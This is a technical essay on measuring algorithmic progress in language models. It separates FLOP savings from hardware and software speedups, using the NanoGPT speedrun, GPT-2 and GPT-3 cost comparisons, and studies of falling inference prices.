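### Counting steps instead of seconds

Researchers who want to avoid timing can count training steps, which don't depend on the chip or the kernels. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest best known for its record times in training a small GPT model, also has a track scored by step count. Entrants can change the optimizer, its schedules, the starting values of the parameters and some other settings, but not the model or the data. The winner is the method that reaches a target error in the fewest steps, however long each step takes.

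Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI coding agents working on this track for two weeks. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. A new record has to beat the old one by more than the statistical noise, so that entrants can't win by picking a lucky random starting point.

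Counting steps in this contest is nearly the same as counting FLOP. The model is fixed, so if the batch size is also fixed, 2% fewer steps means 2% fewer FLOP by the 6ND formula. Neither count includes the optimizer's own work. The new record therefore saves time only if each step takes less than about 2% longer than before. The winning entry combines several additions to Muon, and the contest does not time them.

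In AlgoPerf's 2026 results for the language-modelling task, extra work per step cancelled the benefit of a reduction in steps. Muon in JAX reached the target in 40,724 steps, 13% fewer than the 47,039 of the Adam-type baseline, but each step took 16% longer, so the two runs finished in the same time.

Muon did better in PyTorch, where it needed 12% fewer steps and 16% less time than the best-tuned version of AdamW. The PyTorch version divides Muon's matrix calculations among the GPUs, while in the JAX version every GPU does all of them. Kasimbeg and colleagues found that dividing the work saved little time in language modelling, where the forward and backward passes take most of the time, but a lot in click prediction and translation.

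Ranking the 13 entries by steps instead of time moved none of them by more than one place. That probably understates the difference between the two units, because a method that ran out of time on a task got no score for it in steps either. Dahl and colleagues had rejected steps as a unit for AlgoPerf because entrants can redefine a step. One entrant's step might process twice as many examples as another's, or include several passes through the model.

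Step counts are more useful when reported with the time per step. A paper that gives the number of steps to the target, the batch size, and the time per step on a named machine lets other researchers calculate the elapsed time and chip-hours. If they later time the same step on a newer chip or with better kernels, they can update the result without training the model again.

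## Splitting a measured gain into FLOP savings and other savings

A training run can finish sooner because it does less arithmetic or because the chips do the same arithmetic faster. If an old run and a new run reach the same target on the same hardware, and the analyst has the time and FLOP count of each, one division separates the two effects:

non-FLOP gain = (old time ÷ new time) ÷ (old FLOP ÷ new FLOP)

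Suppose an old method takes 100 hours and 1e21 FLOP, and a new one takes 20 hours and 2.5e20 FLOP. Time fell by a factor of 5 and FLOP by a factor of 4, so the non-FLOP gain is 5/4 = 1.25. This equals the increase in operations per second, so on a fixed chip it is the ratio of new to old utilisation, with both measured against the same peak rate.

In most historical comparisons the hardware changed too, and the analyst has to divide out that change first. With costs in dollars, the calculation becomes:

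non-FLOP gain = cost ratio ÷ hardware price-performance ratio ÷ FLOP ratio

In both versions the non-FLOP gain is what remains after accounting for the other factors, so any error in those factors ends up in it. If the true FLOP saving in the example were fivefold instead of fourfold, there would be no non-FLOP gain.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun suits this method because its hardware and target stay fixed. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, falls to 3.28. That target comes from Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.5.

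To get the FLOP ratio, Hans Gundlach, first author of the small-model study described earlier, asked the AI systems Claude and Codex to estimate the tokens and FLOP that each record used. The estimated FLOP fell almost as much as the time. Gundlach estimates the non-FLOP gain over the whole contest at about 1.1-fold, which implies a FLOP saving of about 29-fold. On the medium track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, he found a larger gap between FLOP and time but still considers FLOP a good proxy.

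A 10% error in the FLOP estimates could erase a 1.1-fold gain, but the baseline's utilisation limits how wrong the split can be. A software developer's blog post about the reproduction (Willison, 2024) puts its training text at 10 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula that is 7.4e18 FLOP, so 45 minutes on eight H100s is 344 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the BF16 peak. Running at the full BF16 peak could have made the run only 2.9 times as fast, so at least 11-fold of the speedup had to come from less arithmetic. If every operation had moved to FP8, the limit would be 5.7-fold and the smallest possible FLOP saving 5.5-fold.

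The token counts also indicate a large FLOP saving. According to a forum discussion, the run needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion by an earlier stage of the contest. With the model size fixed, the formula gives about 13.7 times fewer FLOP.

The non-FLOP gain is so small partly because engineers had made many of the easy savings before the first record, so the speedrun can't measure them. Gundlach points out that the 2024 baseline already had fused kernels, FlashAttention and torch.compile.

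### Checking the 1.1 against individual records

METR classified each record, with help from Claude, by the originality of its idea, where the idea came from, and which part of the training system it changed. Changes to the model's architecture dominated the early records, attention and parallelisation became more important in the middle of the contest, and optimizers and kernels became more important later. This third classification comes closest to a split between FLOP and other savings, but it matches only loosely, because a change to attention can save FLOP, time per FLOP, or both. For example, Record 12 gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for controlling which tokens attend to which, and part of that gain could have come from making fewer comparisons between tokens, which saves FLOP.

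Other records clearly changed only the speed. Record 7 upgraded PyTorch, and the 9% gain that Byrnes cites for the upgrade is close to Gundlach's total for the whole contest.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), a contributor's account, lists a rough saving for each change made as the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. It groups the changes into machine learning, which saved 19 seconds in total, and engineering, which saved 9. The engineering savings include 3 seconds from a newer FlashAttention kernel, 1.5 seconds from loading data in the background, and 1.5 seconds from changing the number of certain scalar parameters from 64 to 56 or 72. The contributor doesn't fully understand that last gain but suspects it comes from memory access patterns.

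Two of the machine-learning changes also belong with the non-FLOP savings. Using BF16 in more places saved half a second. Updating the embedding table and the output layer only every other step saved 4 seconds, because the chips then exchange those updates half as often. With these two included, the non-FLOP savings come to 13.5 of the 28 seconds. Without the non-FLOP savings, the 140-second run would have taken 149 seconds if these two changes are left out of the count and 153.5 seconds if they are included, so the non-FLOP gain in this stretch was 6% to 10%.

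Together with the PyTorch upgrade, that makes 16% to 20%, already more than Gundlach's figure for the full contest. The FLOP estimates may be too rough to show gains of this size. The 1.1 is also a net figure, so changes that make each nominal operation slower, such as Muon's extra matrix calculations, would offset some of the engineers' savings. Gundlach's broader conclusion holds even if the true non-FLOP gain was 1.2 or 1.3, because that would still leave a 24- to 26-fold FLOP saving.

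The measured time also includes kernel warm-up and data loading, which become a larger part of the total as records get shorter. If this work took ten seconds in both the first run and the last, it would be 0.4% of the first run's time and 12% of the last's. Excluding it would raise the time ratio from 31.5 to 35.5 and the non-FLOP gain from 1.1 to 1.24.

### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2024

Gundlach estimated the gains made before the speedrun began by comparing the cost of training GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model at 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and in 2024. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for the original run, which used 32 TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. That comes to about $43,000, and Gundlach uses a range of $43,000 to $50,000. Karpathy's 2024 reproduction cost $672. It trained on fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original,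 and matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage. Gundlach rounds the reduction in tokens to a threefold FLOP saving.

He then divides $50,000 by about 10 for cheaper hardware and by 3 for fewer FLOP, which gives about $1,670. The reproduction cost $672, so he attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to non-FLOP gains. The rounded inputs give 2.5, but his more exact hardware factor of about 11 gives 2.25.

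A bigger problem with the hardware factor is that Gundlach compares the TPU v3's 420 teraFLOP/s with the H100's rate with sparsity, 1,979 teraFLOP/s, at $3.44 an hour for the H100. The TPU figure is an ordinary BF16 rate, so it should be compared with the H100's rate without sparsity, which is 989 teraFLOP/s. This table repeats the calculation with both H100 rates, keeping the threefold FLOP saving.

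| | H100 at 1,979 | H100 at 989 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 teraFLOP/s per dollar an hour | 575 | 288 |
| TPU v3 teraFLOP/s per dollar an hour | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Hardware factor | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Leftover, starting from $50,000 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Leftover, starting from $43,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 |

Using the dense rate moves half of what Gundlach credited to hardware into the leftover non-FLOP gain, which rises to about 4. That gain would then be slightly larger than the FLOP saving over these five years.

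The threefold FLOP saving includes better training text as well as better methods. Gundlach warns that Karpathy's text, a collection of educational web pages, may be closer to what HellaSwag tests. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment replying to Byrnes, shows how much a HellaSwag target can distort a FLOP ratio. Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same HellaSwag score. Measured this way, algorithmic efficiency would have fallen tenfold in two years. Byrnes suggests better training text as one explanation, since Gopher's data contained about 20 times as much text from books.

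### Two other totals for GPT-2

Nanochat costs $73 to train, a 600-fold saving over GPT-2. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizations that don't change the FLOP count, and 8 from better data. Byrnes offers this only as a plausible way to reach 600 and says he didn't check it in detail.

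Byrnes's hardware factor, which assumes a 30% yearly improvement over seven years, holds up. Karpathy's figures give about the same answer. His run took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost $73, or $3 per chip-hour, and an H100's 989 teraFLOP/s at that price is 6.3 times the TPU v3's price-performance. Byrnes's other factors depend on nanochat's utilisation. At 40%, the run used about 3.5e19 FLOP. If GPT-2 used 9.6e20, the FLOP saving is 28-fold and the non-FLOP gain 3.4-fold. At 30%, they are 37-fold and 2.5-fold, close to Byrnes's 40 and 2.5.

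METR also reports two totals for GPT-2. Parker Whitfill estimates a 707-fold reduction in wall-clock time on fixed hardware, including gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. Gundlach estimates a cost reduction of about 75-fold ($50,000 divided by $672). Gundlach's figure includes savings from cheaper chips, which a comparison on fixed hardware leaves out, and it excludes the speedrun because it stops at the 2024 reproduction.

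Dividing Gundlach's 75 by the hardware factor and multiplying by the speedrun's 31.5 makes the two totals more comparable. This gives about 215 with his hardware factor and 430 with the corrected one. The choice of GPT-2 model may explain much of the remaining difference. For GPT-2 small, Gundlach estimates a tenfold saving in tokens instead of threefold, which would raise the 215 to about 715, close to Whitfill's 707. The match could be a coincidence, because METR gives the 707 without a breakdown.

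METR says that Whitfill's FLOP efficiency, like Gundlach's, improved by about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. That is a 27- to 41-fold gain over seven years. Dividing the 707-fold gain by it leaves 17- to 26-fold for everything else. If that remainder includes a tenfold saving in text, the non-FLOP gain is only about 2-fold. If the FLOP rate already includes the text saving, the whole remainder is a non-FLOP gain, several times larger than Gundlach's.

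The non-FLOP gain measured on a fixed modern chip can be large, because old software in FP32 would run far below the chip's BF16 rate. Gundlach's dollar calculation includes the benefit of BF16 circuits in the hardware factor, while a comparison on one modern chip counts the switch to BF16 as a software gain. The two methods could therefore give very different non-FLOP gains for the same history, even with perfect data.

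### GPT-3

A forum post from around the beginning of 2024 applies the same split to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. The original run took 3.14e23 FLOP on 10,000 V100 chips over 14.8 days. The post estimates that OpenAI could train a comparable model with 170 times fewer FLOP and 414 times fewer weighted chip-hours. The weights are the chips' BF16 peak rates, so an H100-hour counts as 7.9 V100-hours. This weighting has the same effect as fixing the chip, so the non-FLOP gain is 414 ÷ 170, or about 2.4.

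If the new run used 414 times less hardware time, it would need about 1,080 H100-hours. A cluster of 1,264 H100s, which has the same total peak rate as the original cluster, would finish it in less than an hour.

Nobody trained such a model for the estimate. The author assigned a range of plausible gains to each of six factors, drew random values from the ranges, and multiplied them together:

| Factor | Median gain | Range |
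|---|---|---|
| Better transformer design and training recipe | 2.5× | 1.25–6× |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2.5× | 1.25–5× |
| Unpublished algorithms | 3.5× | 1.5–13× |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.0× | 1.5–4.5× |
| Higher-quality data | 2.2× | 1–6× |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 1.7–3.3× |

The first five rows are FLOP reductions. Their medians multiply to 144, or 361 with the last row included. The reported figures of 170 and 414 are a little higher, partly because the author raised every random draw below 1 to 1.

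The non-FLOP gain was calculated by division in the speedrun but assumed here, so this estimate isn't independent evidence that non-FLOP gains are smaller than FLOP savings. The assumption has some support. GPT-3's FLOP count and the V100's peak rate imply 19.6% utilisation during training. Google reached 46% with PaLM two years later, a 2.4-fold improvement. MosaicML, an AI training company, reached 40% on 512 H100s. The author also considered FP8, for which one cloud provider claimed a 60% gain, but the latest version of FlashAttention didn't support it at the time. Developers had to choose between FP8 and that version of FlashAttention, so the author couldn't multiply the two gains.

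The FLOP factors rest on weaker evidence. The largest factor, for unpublished algorithms, is a guess based on indirect signs such as the price drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The recipe factor was sixfold in small tests, but the author cut it to 2.5 because such gains often shrink in larger models. The combined range is very wide, and the author gives a 27% chance that the true hardware saving is above 1,000-fold.

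### How far the yearly rates agree

The following table converts the FLOP savings to yearly rates. A saving from better text counts as a FLOP saving here, because the model needs fewer tokens to reach the target.

| Comparison | Period | FLOP saving | Per year | Better text included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | 29× | 1.6× | No |
| Gundlach, speedrun plus text | 2019–2026 | 300× | 2.3× | Yes |
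| Gundlach and colleagues, at 1e18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155× | 1.6× | No |
| Byrnes, nanochat | 2019–2026 | 40× | 1.7× | Yes |
| Forum estimate, GPT-3 | 2020–2024 | 170× | 3.6× | Yes |

At GPT-2's scale, several estimates fall between 1.6 and 1.7, but they don't all count gains from data. Byrnes's rate includes an eightfold gain from data. Without it, he estimates that learning algorithms improved by 26% a year. Gundlach's speedrun rate excludes gains from data, and including them raises it to 2.3.

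Gundlach's rate also depends on spreading the speedrun's gain over seven years, although all of it happened in 22 months. Over the contest alone, the FLOP saving is about 6-fold a year. Gundlach counts from 2019 because the baseline reproduces a 2019 model, and METR's classification of the ideas by origin supports this choice. Ideas that entrants took directly from papers and libraries contributed a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted from existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented 1.6-fold. Most of the gain therefore came from applying outside work, much of it older than the contest, to an old design.

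The speedrun rate implies about a 6.8-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, whereas the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues predict a 2.85-fold gain for the same years. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models, that entrants tuned their programs to the benchmark, and that his earlier study missed some innovations. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has also said some tricks probably won't scale. A rate of about 1.6-fold a year therefore seems reasonable for small models, but it is weak evidence about frontier ones. The GPT-3 rate is much higher, but it falls to 2.6-fold a year without the guess about unpublished algorithms.

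### How one uncertain input moves the remainder

OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2's training made over its data. Epoch AI's notes give 12 as the most likely number and about 20 as the average over all plausible values. Gundlach uses 10, which he says could be too high or too low by a factor of three. Each pass covers about 10.7 billion tokens and adds 9.6e19 FLOP. The next table shows how the number of passes affects the comparison with Karpathy's reproduction, using 30 billion tokens and $672 for the reproduction and $43,000 for the original run. At ten passes the FLOP saving is 3.6-fold instead of Gundlach's rounded 3, so the non-FLOP gain is a little lower than in his calculation.

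| Passes | GPT-2 FLOP | FLOP saving | Non-FLOP gain, H100 at 989 | Non-FLOP gain, H100 at 1,979 | GPT-2 utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.8e20 | 1.4× | 8.2× | 4.1× | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6e20 | 3.6× | 3.3× | 1.6× | 12% |
| 12 | 1.2e21 | 4.3× | 2.7× | 1.4× | 14% |
| 20 | 1.9e21 | 7.1× | 1.6× | 0.8× | 24% |
| 30 | 2.9e21 | 10.7× | 1.1× | 0.5× | 35% |

Other published totals fall within the same range. The blogger dynomight settles on 1e21 FLOP but also cites an estimate of 2.5e21, which would imply about 26 passes and a non-FLOP gain of only 1.3.

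The utilisation column, which divides GPT-2's FLOP by the most that 32 TPU v3 devices could have done in 168 hours, can help narrow the range. Ten passes imply 12% utilisation, which is low even for 2019. If GPT-2 ran at the 19.6% that OpenAI reached with GPT-3 a year later, it made about 17 passes. The reproduction ran at about 39% of the H100's dense peak, so at that rate the non-FLOP gain would be about 2.0. This is close to Gundlach's 2.25 because his H100 rate was too high and his number of passes was probably too low, and the two errors largely cancel.

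Gundlach rejected 20 passes because they gave a non-FLOP gain below 1, which he called nonsensical. With the dense H100 rate the gain is 1.6, so that objection no longer applies. The gain can also fall below 1 when the hardware changes, because software may reach a smaller share of a newer chip's peak rate. Karpathy's GPT-2 small took 90 minutes on eight A100s, and the speedrun took 45 minutes on eight H100s. The H100's peak rate is 3.2 times the A100's, but the run was only twice as fast, which gives a non-FLOP gain of 0.63. The 45 minutes may itself be a conversion from another machine, since the speedrun contributor calls it "an equivalent of 45 minutes".

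## Measuring progress by dollar cost and market price

The GPT-2 comparisons covered the cost of training a model. Prices for inference, which means running a model after training, are much easier to find because developers and hosting companies publish what they charge per million tokens. Several research groups have estimated progress from how fast these prices fall. But the prices include the seller's profit, so they can fall even when the cost of inference stays the same.

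### The price equation

Dividing the price of a chip-hour by the operations a chip does in an hour gives the cost of one FLOP. Multiplying that by the FLOP a task needs, and by the seller's markup, gives the price of the task:

price per task = markup × chip-hour price ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × FLOP per token × tokens per task

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two FLOP for each parameter the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and runs on H100s at $3 an hour and 10% utilisation, including idle time. Each chip does 3.56e17 FLOP an hour, enough for 1.78 million tokens, so a million tokens cost $1.69 to supply. With a markup of 2, the customer pays $3.37 per million tokens, or 1.7 cents for a task that takes 5,000 tokens.

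The factors multiply, so their yearly changes do too. Suppose that over a year the markup falls from 2 to 1.6, hardware price-performance rises 1.3-fold, utilisation rises from 10% to 12%, and a better model uses half the FLOP per token but generates 1.5 times as many tokens. The price per token falls by a factor of 1.25 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 2 = 3.9, and the price per task falls by a factor of 3.9 ÷ 1.5 = 2.6. The FLOP per task falls by a factor of only 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33. An estimate of algorithmic progress for that year could therefore be 3.9, 2.6 or 1.33, depending on the measure used.

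### Prices as a measure of productivity

Economists have a standard way to infer productivity from prices, which they call the dual measure. The usual measure compares the quantities of inputs and outputs, while the dual measure compares their prices. If the inputs cost the same as last year and the output sells for half as much, the producer must be getting twice as much output from each input, as long as the markup hasn't changed. In percentage terms, and for small changes:

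productivity growth = growth in input prices − growth in output price + growth in markup

Analysts who use prices usually drop the last term. This assumes that markups stay constant, but not that sellers make no profit, because a constant markup cancels out of a comparison between two years. If a seller cuts its markup from 3 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the price halves, and the dual measure without the last term wrongly shows productivity doubling.

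A stable markup is a strong assumption in this market, partly because the markup has to cover training costs as well as profit. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the economics of inference, treats training as a sunk cost of $1 million to $400 million. A developer that recovers $100 million over 50 trillion tokens has to add $2 per million tokens to the cost of the chips. If its customers buy ten times as many tokens, it has to add only $0.20. The price per token can therefore fall because a model has become popular.

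### Which chip price to use

The chip-hour price can come from the purchase price, an amortised cost or a rental rate. A purchase price is the easiest to look up, but it has to be amortised, or spread over the chip's working life, to give an hourly cost. A chip that costs an assumed $30,000 and works 80% of the hours in four years costs $1.07 per working hour, before electricity, buildings and networking. Over six years, it costs $0.71. A rental rate needs no assumptions about the chip's lifespan or use, but it includes the owner's profit and changes with supply and demand.

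The choice between rental rate and amortised cost also changes what counts as markup. If power and other running costs add $0.60 an hour, a chip amortised over four years costs its owner $1.67 an hour. If the same chip rents for $3 an hour, the rental rate includes the owner's profit in the cost of supply, while the amortised cost leaves it in the markup. Either measure is workable, but switching between them from one year to the next changes the measured cost 1.8-fold.

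*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses Epoch AI's estimate that, over the long run, FLOP per dollar rises about 30% a year. At that rate, the cost of running an unchanged model on unchanged software falls by a factor of 1.3, or about 23%, each year. A 30% fall in cost would instead mean a 43% rise in FLOP per dollar. Confusing the two rates has affected a widely used estimate of algorithmic progress.

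Rental rates can move differently from this trend. The H100 rate fell from $3.44 an hour in Gundlach's calculation for 2024 to about $3 for the later nanochat run, which would make any H100 run look 13% cheaper with the same code and FLOP. A chip shortage could push the rate back up and make the same run look less efficient. Rates in the IntuitionLabs survey differ between sellers by much more than 13%.

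### Epoch AI's price milestones

Epoch AI measured the fall in inference prices by choosing milestones on six benchmarks, such as the score of the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. For each milestone, it listed successively cheaper models that matched or beat the score, and fitted a steady yearly rate of decline to their prices. These are the models for GPT-4's score:

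| Release | Model | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 0.12 |

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching this milestone fell 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. Epoch AI's rate is higher because its fitted line starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. Neither rate describes the history well, because the price fell 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and hardly at all in the next seven. Hardware price-performance would have improved by only about 14% in six months, so almost all of the 115-fold fall came from smaller models, better serving or lower markups.

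Across all the milestones, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. In Epoch AI's table, the 900-fold rate is for the milestone of GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models released within seven months, with prices falling from $7.50 to $0.12. That is a 62-fold drop, and the yearly rate assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warns that the fastest declines are recent and may not last.

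These are prices per token, which understate the cost of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in the earlier study and adds that that study's benchmarks were probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data. It estimates the decline for a given capability at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

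The same article gives an example in which the price per token rose while the cost of reaching a given score fell. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used some 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about 3-fold because each token cost nearly three times as much.

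### *The Price of Progress*

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of inference prices, multiplies the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest price any provider charged. Past prices came from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that tracks AI models, covering April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond; OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems; and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software repairs.

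They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price of running the benchmark) = constant + a × performance + b × time

The performance term is the log of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and b gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. In the main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Among these frontier models, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval of 0.7 to 32 includes the possibility of no progress.

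To estimate algorithmic progress from prices, Gundlach and colleagues restricted the sample to open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. They argue that competition keeps hosts from charging much more than the GPUs cost, so the price trend should mostly reflect technical change. They then divided this trend by the yearly gain in hardware price-performance, which left about 3-fold a year for algorithmic progress. They also estimated the effect of competition by dividing the price trend for all models by the trend for open-weight ones, which gave 5.3 ÷ 4.6 = 1.15-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME.

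Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in adjusting for hardware. They cite Epoch AI's 30% yearly trend as a fall in cost, and their adjusted figures are the raw ones divided by 1.43. The trend is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, so the divisor should be 1.3.

| Benchmark and sample | Yearly price fall | Divided by 1.43 | Divided by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, frontier, all models | 5.3× | 3.7× | 4.1× |
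| GPQA Diamond, frontier, open-weight | 4.6× | 3.2× | 3.5× |
| GPQA Diamond, every open-weight model | 1.2× | 0.85× | 0.93× |
| AIME, frontier, all models | 11.7× | 8.2× | 9.0× |
| AIME, frontier, open-weight | 4.7× | 3.3× | 3.6× |
| AIME, every open-weight model | 2.7× | 1.9× | 2.0× |

The correction raises the 3-fold estimate to about 3.5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the original figure, 3.22-fold, for the algorithmic part of the decline and gives the hardware part as about 1.3-fold, although the 3.22 comes from dividing by 1.43. The error matters little because the 90% interval is wide, from 1.5 to 6.8.

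The choice of models matters far more. When the sample included every open-weight model, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware improvements alone. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the slower decline to developers designing for other goals, such as speed, rather than for these benchmarks. The frontier sample fits the definition of algorithmic efficiency, which concerns the cheapest known way to reach a target. But it also favours models whose scores or prices happened to be unusually good, so some of the measured progress may be luck.

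The rate also depends heavily on the target performance level. Among models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, and in the lowest range it fell 1.7-fold. Dividing both by 1.3 gives algorithmic rates of 24-fold and 1.3-fold, a spread that an average of about 3-fold does not show.

These rates don't measure what users of the best models pay. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model at any given time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and generate more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best score costs ten times as much as before.

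### A price index for the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market instead of following its cheapest models. The index covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Zhu compared two versions. A matched-model index follows each model's price from month to month, as statistical agencies often do for software. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how the price would have changed if model quality had stayed the same. Zhu measured quality by combining 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale.

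The matched-model index fell about 7% a year, while the main hedonic index fell about 40% a year, meaning the price of a given quality fell by a factor of about 1.67 annually. The two differ because providers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release better ones at similar prices, an improvement that a matched-model index does not capture. The average posted price rose slightly over the period.

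Even the hedonic decline is much slower than the 5- to 10-fold yearly falls that Gundlach and colleagues found. Dividing it by 1.3 to account for hardware leaves only 1.28-fold a year for everything else. Zhu's range of estimates, from 1.4- to 2.4-fold, leaves 1.1- to 1.9-fold. Zhu's declines are slower partly because they are averages across the market. But the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of quality also fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level.

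The period studied probably explains more. Half the decline in Zhu's main index came in February and September 2025, when new models arrived, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February and GPT-5 mini and nano in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting in February 2025 instead of January reduces the yearly decline from 40% to 35%. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported a faster decline, but Zhu had taken that month's prices from a different source, and the apparent fall mostly reflected the switch.

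The quality scale is another source of uncertainty. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs of contamination. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged but lowered the yearly decline to between 29% and 32%. The rate can change even when the ranking doesn't, because the regression depends on how far apart the models are in quality as well as on their order.

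Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, and the results depend entirely on the window:

| Method | Period | Yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|---|
| One regression over all months | April 2025 – July 2026 | +36% |
| Seven-month windows | September 2025 – July 2026 | +120% |
| Thirteen-month windows | March – July 2026 | −38% |

The intervals for all these estimates include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version. The problem is that Artificial Analysis measured each model's token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

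Zhu's data also cannot be used to test a newer Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman, which, according to Zhu, found that the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen 13-fold per year since 2023. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget, and Zhu has per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier. Emberson and Roodman's approach is closer to the definition of algorithmic efficiency, but Zhu's index better reflects posted prices in general.

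### Is the remainder really algorithmic?

The price equation implies that dividing the open-weight price trend by the trend in hardware price-performance gives the change in FLOP per task multiplied by any change in markup or utilisation. The resulting estimate of 3-fold a year measures algorithmic progress only if markup and utilisation stayed the same.

Competition between hosts may have lowered the markup. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models because hosts of the same model compete, but that competition could have intensified while they were collecting prices. The investment firm a16z named competition as one reason for falling prices in 2024, saying that low-cost hosts of open models had reduced profit margins. If hosts cut their prices from 2 times cost to 1.2 times cost over the 19 months of the study, that would account for a 1.38-fold yearly fall, and the 3.5-fold remainder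 on GPQA Diamond would drop to 2.6-fold.

A host that subsidizes its service to attract customers has a markup below 1, which makes the service look more efficient than it is. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a promotional price of five cents would stay in the data. They also excluded price increases, which they saw mainly when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model. If some of those hosts had been selling at a loss, the increases were a return to normal prices, and excluding them makes prices appear to fall faster. Unpublished discounts could bias the estimate in either direction, because the studies use only list prices.

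Batch size can change the cost of a token more than any of these. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads every parameter from memory and does about two FLOP with it. In a 16-bit format, that is one FLOP per byte, so an A100 with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth can do at most 2 teraFLOP/s, or 0.6% of its peak. If it generates tokens for 32 users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them, and the limit rises to 64 teraFLOP/s, or 21%. This cuts the cost per token by up to 32-fold on the same model and chip, though the real saving is smaller because the chip also has to read each user's stored keys and values for attention.

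Serving many users at once gets the most from each GPU but makes each user wait longer, as Tom's Hardware describes in its report on InferenceMax, a benchmark of serving costs. Gundlach and colleagues use the lowest price available, which may come from a slow service. A host with more customers can also fill larger batches, so prices can fall simply because demand has grown.

Quantised serving, which stores the model's parameters in fewer bits, cuts memory traffic in the same way. With 4-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones, the chip does the same number of FLOP but reads a quarter as many bytes, so it does four FLOP per byte instead of one. The model may get slightly worse, however, and the studies can miss this. Gundlach and colleagues combine scores from Epoch AI's tests with prices from the cheapest host, which may be serving a more heavily quantised version than the one Epoch AI tested.

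Speculative decoding raises the FLOP count. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes about as long as generating one token when memory is the bottleneck. Suppose the large model processes five positions per pass and yields three usable tokens on average. It does 1.67 times as many FLOP per token but reads its parameters a third as often. With few users, the time per token falls almost threefold. With a batch large enough to keep the chip busy with arithmetic, the extra FLOP slow generation down. The effect of speculative decoding on price therefore depends on the host's traffic.

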